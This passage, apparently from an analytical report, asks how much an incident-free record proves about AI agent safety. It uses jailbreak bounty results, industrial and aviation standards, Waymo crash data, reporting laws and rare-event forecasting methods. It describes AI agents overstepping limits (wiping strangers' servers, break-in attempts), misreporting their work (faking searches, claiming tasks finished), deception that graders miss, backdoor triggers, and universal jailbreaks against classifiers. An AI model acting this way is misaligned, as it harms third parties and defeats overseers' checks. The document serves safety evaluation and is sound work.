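If breaches came at a constant rate of λ per hour of attack, R(e) would be e^(−λe). This is the same formula as for hours of operation, so the rule of three would still apply. The example record looks much smaller when measured in hours of attack. If one session in 10,000 was a serious attempt to turn the agent against a stranger's server, the six months would contain 1,000 such sessions, or 250 hours of attack, and the 95% bound would be one successful attack per 83 hours of attack. Three people working full time could do 250 hours of testing in about two weeks.

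The rate may not be constant, though. Attackers are likely to try their most promising ideas first, which would make success less likely over time, but they also learn from their failures. Someone guessing a password from a list of n possibilities, without repeating any, has a 1/n chance on the first guess and 1/(n − m) after m failures. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this person could also sell the list of failed guesses to another attacker.

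The two tendencies might cancel out. If many attackers come one after another and each gives up fairly soon, the owner might also see something close to a constant rate. But the formula then treats a thousand people spending an hour each the same as one person spending a thousand hours, and Littlewood and colleagues questioned whether that was reasonable. They wanted experiments to settle such points. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment.

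Backdoors are harder to fit into this scheme because almost all the effort goes into planting one before the system is in use, and triggering it takes very little. The number of hours spent attacking the finished system would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from someone who already knows the trigger.

### After the first success

An accidental failure usually has little effect on the chance of another, but an attacker who succeeds once can repeat the attack and tell other people how to do it. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues expected some breaches to come in clusters.

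In the example record, the zero-failure bound allows an average of one destructive action every two months. If somebody published a reliable way to cause one, and people used it in 1% of sessions, the same agent would take about 550 destructive actions a day. If the developer took two weeks to find and block the technique, there would be about 7,700, so the speed of the response could matter more than the length of the clean record before it.

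Anthropic takes this into account in a draft scale for rating *jailbreaks*, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. One of the scale's four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The same jailbreak can therefore be rated more severe once someone posts it online.

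### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

A developer can also pay people to attack the system and count the hours they spend. Anthropic did this with its constitutional classifiers, which are filters on a model's inputs and outputs, trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic was looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in some field.

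*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a bounty for jailbreaking a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one. The paper's central estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours on attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though its headline figure is over 3,000 hours.

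With no failures in 4,720 hours of attack, the upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Across the interval, it ranges from one per 1,100 to one per 2,500. One report first looked like a success, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers and didn't count it. Excluding it is fair for a claim about the classifiers, but a claim about the whole system should include it, which would raise the bound to one per 1,000 hours.

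Either bound applies only to attackers with skill, incentives and access similar to the participants'. They knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after feedback. They got paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

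### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* credits the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty", presumably meaning this challenge, because the invitation-only bounty had found none.

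The two results are statistically compatible. At the upper bound from the first test, 3,700 hours of attack would produce 2.3 universal jailbreaks on average, so finding one would have been unsurprising even if the systems had been identical.

Anthropic's public challenge probably tested an updated version of the system rather than the prototype. Anthropic doesn't explicitly say which version it used, but the challenge was about chemical weapons, which the updated version was trained to block. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product, while the updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The challenge also had an automatic grader that told people whether an answer was detailed enough, which real attackers wouldn't have.

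The timing of the four successes doesn't fit a constant success rate very well. If each had been equally likely to come at any point in the week, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been about 1 in 150. Participants needed time to work through eight levels, and Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day. The classifiers stayed the same throughout, so the rise in successes came from what the attackers were doing.

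Even a perfect result in these tests would have been mostly evidence about the classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with the updated classifiers.

### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further paid attacks on four systems, this time with eight questions. In the paper, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets a system to answer more than five of them in enough detail.

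| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Attackers took an average of 27 hours, by their own count, to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the previous-generation system. Like the prototype, that system checked inputs and outputs separately, but it was tuned to refuse far less ordinary traffic. The prototype's clean record over thousands of hours would have been a poor guide to how well this system would resist attacks.

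The two-stage version's record of no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts holds only for people in the bounty programme. Expert attackers outside the programme, who had more skill and better automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort.

The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but Cunningham and colleagues tested it least. If it were no better than the previous generation, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. It went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, which puts an upper bound on the rate of one per 580 hours. That is weaker than the prototype's bound of one per 1,600 hours, even though the newer system may well be more secure.

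### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used a similar test before releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that participants in an external bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. For 1,000 hours, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. If people then spent 10,000 hours attacking the released model, an average of 30 universal jailbreaks would be consistent with that bound.

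Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The US government also learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

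Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak as of 30 June. If only universal jailbreaks count, Fable still had a clean record, even though a narrower bypass had led to its suspension three days after release.

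Anthropic also said that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks was probably impossible. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

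## Rules other industries set for operating history

Makers of industrial control systems and aircraft equipment also want credit for years of trouble-free use. Their safety standards allow this but require much more than a large number of operating hours.

### "Proven in use" in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes. It gives each safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor gets too hot, a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. Higher levels require lower failure rates. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list how much failure-free operation would support each level at 95% confidence:

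| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands | Failure probability per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in a million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

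These figures again come from the rule of three, applied to the lenient end of each level. SIL 2, for example, covers hourly failure rates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, suggests that a component should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed, because it is only part of a safety function. That is a reason to start from the strict end instead, which makes every requirement in the table ten times larger.

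The example record's 2.5 million agent-hours would comfortably support SIL 1 under the lenient figures and fall just short under the strict ones. If counted as 10 million demands, the same record would pass SIL 4 under both sets of figures. But the standard reserves the per-demand scale for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, so the per-hour scale would apply to a busy agent.

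A component needs more than operating hours to count as proven in use. Its function must be limited and clearly specified. The evidence must come from one specific version, used in conditions that are the same as those of the new use or sufficiently close, and the manufacturer must have a dependable way of recording failures.

Ladkin notes that the standard doesn't set numerical targets like these for software. It treats software failures as design flaws and relies mainly on recommended development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood think that software in a safety function still inherits a numerical target, but they know of very few cases where anyone has adequately shown that the software met it.

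### What engineers object to

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, a sizeable number of developers want to "put in the numbers" and declare their software good enough for some safety integrity level (SIL). They describe a client with an operating system that has run for about 100 million hours without a failure, over three times what SIL 3 requires. The hourly formula assumes that the risk of failure at any moment doesn't depend on what happened before. But an operating system carries information forward from startup to shutdown, so the natural trial is a whole run, with everything the system received during it as a single input. Linux even carries information from one run to the next, because it leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers.

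They also argue that the client's future inputs would have to be exactly the ones in the log, and say that how anyone could show this "remains a mystery". The mathematics requires only that the future inputs be independent draws from the same mix, but even that is hard to show in practice.

In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The manufacturer leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they seem irrelevant. A new customer's equipment then occasionally sends that combination, and the software fails each time, although the customer's inputs otherwise match the history.

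In another case, a developer had tried to make sure that a program didn't use GPS signals, and assured assessors that it didn't. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without incident wouldn't have revealed the dependence if the signal had always been available.

A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reports that the German national committee considered the standard's 2010 criteria inappropriate. Most people discussing the problem doubted that companies would have enough data of the necessary quality even for SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood accept operating history as evidence in some cases. In a talk with the same title as their paper, Ladkin (2016) listed what works, including detailed logs of every relevant parameter with no failures, hidden or otherwise.

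### Service history in aviation

Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for software on airliners, applicants normally submit evidence about development, such as traceable requirements, reviews and tests. They can instead earn some certification credit from "product service history", usually for software that already exists, but they have to propose this to the regulator in the certification plan. The standard sets no required number of hours for that history.

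The applicant must show that the history is relevant, that there is enough of it, and that people reported and analysed problems. Uncontrolled changes to the program during the period can invalidate the history. If the new environment differs from the old one, the applicant must do extra verification to cover the difference.

DO-178C allows an operating history to include faults, but the applicant should analyse the problem reports to identify which ones affected safety, what caused them and whether a correction followed. An operator with many well-understood minor faults on record may therefore have a better case than one with no recorded faults and no reporting system. The standard also gives no credit for estimated software failure rates, because the available methods don't give enough confidence at the levels aircraft need.

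### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are the best-documented modern case. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It publishes its crashes and its mileage, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

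| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the areas where it drives most. The human benchmark varies widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day.

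The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, independently obtained similar results. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

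Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would barely support a claim to be safer. For this reason, Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. The results for some crash types are also uncertain. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference that chance could easily explain.

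Freeways are missing from the comparison because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. They account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo began taking passengers onto Californian freeways in November 2025, and a year later the state barred its driverless cars from them as an "imminent hazard". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, so a crash count would have missed them even if it had covered freeways.

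Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May had already led to corrections that didn't solve the problem. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles. Waymo replies to this kind of objection that pooling releases is normal in vehicle-safety research, and that recent miles make up most of its total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides some support for pooling, citing an earlier analysis that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. The advantage has apparently lasted through many releases, though an average can't rule out a bad release. Waymo makes a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, rather than using the crash comparison.

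### Why some failures can be better than none

Waymo's safety record is much stronger evidence in Phoenix than in the Atlanta area, although its reduction in serious-injury crashes was 90% in Phoenix and 100% in Atlanta. Waymo had no such crashes over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9, so cars no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Phoenix, Waymo had about one over 92 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 9.5. Cars no safer than human drivers would have a less than 0.1% chance of having one or none there.

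This comparison needs a human baseline, which the example record lacks. If human contractors would have destroyed a stranger's data 60 times in the same 10 million jobs, the clean record would support a claim that the agent does so at least 95% less often. If they would have done so only twice, an agent no better than they are would still have a 14% chance of a clean record.

Failures also let analysts estimate a rate rather than only set an upper limit on it. With 183 injury crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 15% either way. With a large enough count, analysts can also compare types of failure. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The crashes show, too, that the reporting system catches at least some of the events it is meant to record.

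Waymo's record would still have been better evidence of safety with no serious crashes in 271 million miles instead of three. Most of what the record adds comes from counting milder failures as well as the worst ones.

### A frontier model against the same conditions

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available, would meet some of these conditions if a developer used it to run an agent like the one in the example:

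| Condition | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Enough operation | Yes, for modest failure rates. A popular agent can run for 3 million hours within months. |
| A limited, specified function | No. Users can ask for almost anything. |
| One controlled version | Partly. The developer can freeze the model's weights, but prompts, tools and safeguards often change around them. |
| Runs that start from the same state | Only if the agent keeps no notes and earlier sessions haven't altered the systems it works on. |
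| Comparable conditions of use | Not for open-ended work, because new users and new permissions bring new situations. |
| Reliable recording of failures | Partly. Software can save every transcript, but Anthropic's routine checks missed all four of its known cybersecurity incidents. |
| No hidden dependencies | Unknown. The agent may rely on a website or a warning message that nobody has thought to remove in a test. |
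| A human baseline | Not yet for destructive actions. |

A narrower product's record could meet most of the conditions. For example, a developer could stop updating an agent that only renames invoices for one accounting firm, clear its memory after each batch and have clerks check every result. But that record would support a claim only about renaming that firm's invoices.

### Laws that create AI incident records

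Several new laws require AI developers to report some failures to a public authority. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing "systemic risk".

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
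|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with model weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same events | 72 hours |
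| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose the agent in the example wiped a stranger's server and the repairs cost $200,000. Unless somebody was hurt, or the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, the developer would not have to report it. The agent could do this to a hundred different people without creating an entry in the state's records. The EU's definition might cover such an incident, but only if the harm to property counted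 as serious.

On the facts Anthropic has published, its four cybersecurity incidents also seem to fall below California's threshold. The deadlines don't help with failures that nobody notices, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The public won't see most of what developers report, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public-records law and provides for an anonymised annual summary instead.

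None of these laws requires developers to publish how much their systems are used along with their incidents. The US rules for driverless cars likewise require companies to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly number of recorded driverless-car incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, but a regulator who saw only the incident count for a fast-growing AI service couldn't tell whether a rise came from worse behaviour or more use.

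The driverless-car rules have a much lower threshold. Companies must report any crash in which somebody alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, and until 2025 they even had to report a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. IIHS examined 736 crashes and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. An equivalent rule for AI agents would cover the deleted folder and the break-in attempt that stopped at a password prompt.

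## Estimating failures too rare to have been seen

An incident-free log doesn't distinguish sessions that came close to a failure from those that didn't. In one session the agent may never have come close to accessing a stranger's server, while in another a slightly different random choice of words might have led it to wipe one. A developer who still has the model and the transcripts can recover some of this information by running the same situations many times and measuring how close each came to a failure. Other methods replay old traffic with a new model, or count the milder events that precede a serious one.

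### How likely each query is to go wrong

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one when repeated. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful questions. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

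Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows in a regular way as the set gets larger. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 the share is about 1 in 1,000, and for the tenth highest about 1 in 100.
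4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many random values tends towards one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume that for their scores it is the Gumbel distribution. In that distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

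Suppose the line for an invented evaluation of 1,000 queries passes through 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest query and 1 in a million for the tenth riskiest. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies ln p by two thirds:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
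| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 10 million | 1 in 6 |

Running each of the 1,000 evaluation queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet the line implies about 13 failures in 10 million queries. About three quarters of them would come from queries that each fail less than once in 60 tries. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the total risk could be high even though no single query was likely to fail.

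### How well the forecasts held

The main tests concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Jones and colleagues used as few as 100 queries to make forecasts for sets of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true highest elicitation probability, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

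To save compute, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, though real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers to 10,000 queries and looked for a key word, and their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also gave a model 100,000 different system prompts and forecast its highest chance of choosing a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

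The method helps forecast failures in a long deployment from a short record. It would be most useful to the developer in the example before release, because an actual record of 10 million clean sessions would be strong evidence against a forecast of 13 failures.

### Kinds of query that the sample missed

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distribution changes, and they warn that attackers adapt and people put models to new uses. Even without such a change, a random evaluation set can miss a rare kind of query. If high-stakes sessions make up 1 in 10,000 of the example agent's traffic, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the other sessions.

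Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one test, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

One remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning it until its riskiest queries fall close to the forecast line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the fine-tuning can use only the kinds of query people have already collected, so a kind nobody has thought of could still fall far above the line.

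### Measuring very small probabilities

Directly measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million takes millions of runs. Angell and colleagues need far fewer because they use *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. They make the model less safe by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it.

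In a simplified case, the altered model answers harmfully one time in five, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model would be harmful, while 500 samples from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

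The same estimates suggest that an incident-free session is weak evidence of how a model would respond even to the same request in different words. For one query to the model Phi-4, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Earlier work varied the input instead of the answer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random text to tiny language models and estimated how often each would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, a range that could easily include the example agent's failure rate. Wu and Hilton gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs and checked its estimates against 4.3 billion runs.

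One approach was importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token. The other extrapolated from the model's activations without having to find a trigger. Its main version split each sample of activations into two parts, assumed that the parts varied independently, and recombined parts from different samples. This can produce 4.3 billion artificial samples from 65,000 real ones. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling.

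Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no trigger and gave an estimate of zero, which is no more useful than an incident-free log. The recombination method tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method works in stages. It estimates what share of activations come partway to producing the token, then what share of those come closer, and multiplies the shares together. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. A developer who worries mainly about underestimating a danger might still prefer the recombination method because it tends to overestimate.

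The staged approach also works on large commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. Their method needs no access to the models' internals and can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues caution that the results aren't estimates of how often such answers occur in deployment.

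A clean record gives only an upper bound on a failure rate, whereas these methods can estimate the rate itself. They don't show whether the chosen inputs resemble real use, and they work only for failures that software can recognise. Software can easily recognise an overlong answer, but recognising that an agent has damaged a third party's system can require knowing who owns the server and what happened in a hundred earlier steps. Angell and colleagues have so far tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

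### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A new model has no deployment record on the day of its release. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, the replay method mentioned earlier, provides a substitute. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a grading model to check the new model's replies in the simulation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they used the same grader on real replies to compare their forecasts with what happened. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4.

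The median error was a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI reports tail errors roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Like most of the largest errors, this one seems to have come mainly from imperfect simulation. Williams and colleagues have since changed the replay software to match the real product more closely.

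OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. Overall, these replay forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But eleven kinds of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay forecast was closer than that assumption for eight of them.

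OpenAI's replay can measure failure rates only down to about one in 200,000 messages. The example record's bound is far lower, at one in 3.3 million sessions, so replaying that record with the old agent would add little. Replay narrows the gap between an old version and a new one, but it is unlikely to catch the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

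Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed are harder to rule out. If a known kind never appeared in 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would put its rate below 1 in 233,000. For unknown kinds, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Their threshold was therefore about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but it might not always notice ten cases.

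### Agents with simulated tools

An agent's session is harder to replay because it depends on files and servers that may have changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to generate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI's staff had run with GPT-5.4 and replayed the final turn of each with GPT-5.5.

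The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only network services. To test its realism, another model was given a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

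This is a promising source of evidence about the example agent, because wiping a simulated server harms nobody. The developer could also add opportunities that were rare in real sessions. But the test of realism used ordinary work. If an agent broke into a machine that the original session never touched, the simulator would have to invent the machine's contents, and the agent might notice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when the new model acts very differently. Replay also only partly solves the detection problem, because their graders can miss deception that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

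### What outsiders can do with public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could be used instead. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use. The estimates were typically off by a factor of about three. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds.

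WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also state that a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. An outsider who found no cases could therefore rule out rates above about 1 in 33,000, but only for conversations like those in WildChat. The replay gives outsiders evidence about everyday chat that they would otherwise lack, but almost none about whether an agent would wipe a stranger's server.

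There is one hint that everyday chat can reveal something about more serious situations. Sheahan and Carroll used a model to check replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misbehaviour, then compared the resulting ranking of AI models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For the 11 models in both, the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This may be because ordinary conduct predicts conduct in high-stakes situations, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which.

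### Counting near misses

The developer can also search the existing log for *near misses*, events that would have become failures if one more thing had gone wrong, such as a break-in attempt that stops at a password prompt. If every destructive action has to begin with such an attempt, then

failure rate = near misses per session × share of near misses that become failures.

Suppose the example record contains 400 attempts and none succeeded. The first factor is 400 in 10 million. With no successes in 400 attempts, the 95% bound on the second factor is about 3 in 400. Multiplying them cancels the 400s and gives 3 in 10 million, the same bound as before. Near misses can't lower the bound by themselves, because the second factor still depends on the same count of zero successes.

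They do help if the developer can measure the second factor separately. Suppose testers stage 3,000 similar attempts against dummy servers, and all of them fail. After allowing for chance in both factors, the bound on the failure rate falls to about 5 in 100 million, less than a fifth of the original. Reaching that bound with clean sessions alone would take more than two more years at the usual pace.

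This is the same multiplication the staged methods use, and it is valid only if every route to failure passes through the stage the developer counts. An agent that already holds a valid password doesn't have to break in, so its destructive actions would be missing from both factors and the bound wouldn't apply to them. The staged attempts also have to be as easy to complete as the real ones.

Near misses are more useful than failures for spotting a change. Four hundred in six months is about 15 a week, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out within a week or two. If failures doubled from three to six every six months, it could take the developer about a year to be reasonably sure that the rate had changed. Jones and colleagues suggest similarly tracking the highest elicitation probability in current traffic to see how close a model is to producing the behaviour.

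A near-miss count becomes harder to interpret if the developer trains the agent specifically to stop trying passwords. The attempts would become rarer even if the agent remained just as willing to destroy a stranger's data when it found another way in.

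## From rates to dispositions

A near-miss count, like a failure rate, describes what the agent has done, but the developer's original claim was about what the agent is disposed to do. To judge that claim, an assessor has to consider which dispositions the agent might have and how likely each was to produce a clean record.

### How a clean record changes the odds

Suppose a bad disposition would make the agent fail in a fraction r of sessions, and the developer would notice each failure with probability d. Over n sessions, the developer should expect nrd incidents on average, and the chance of seeing none is about

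e^(−nrd).

An agent without the disposition never fails in this way, so its record is certain to be clean. The *likelihood ratio*, the chance of a clean record with the disposition divided by the chance without it, is therefore e^(−nrd). The assessor multiplies the prior odds of the disposition by this ratio.

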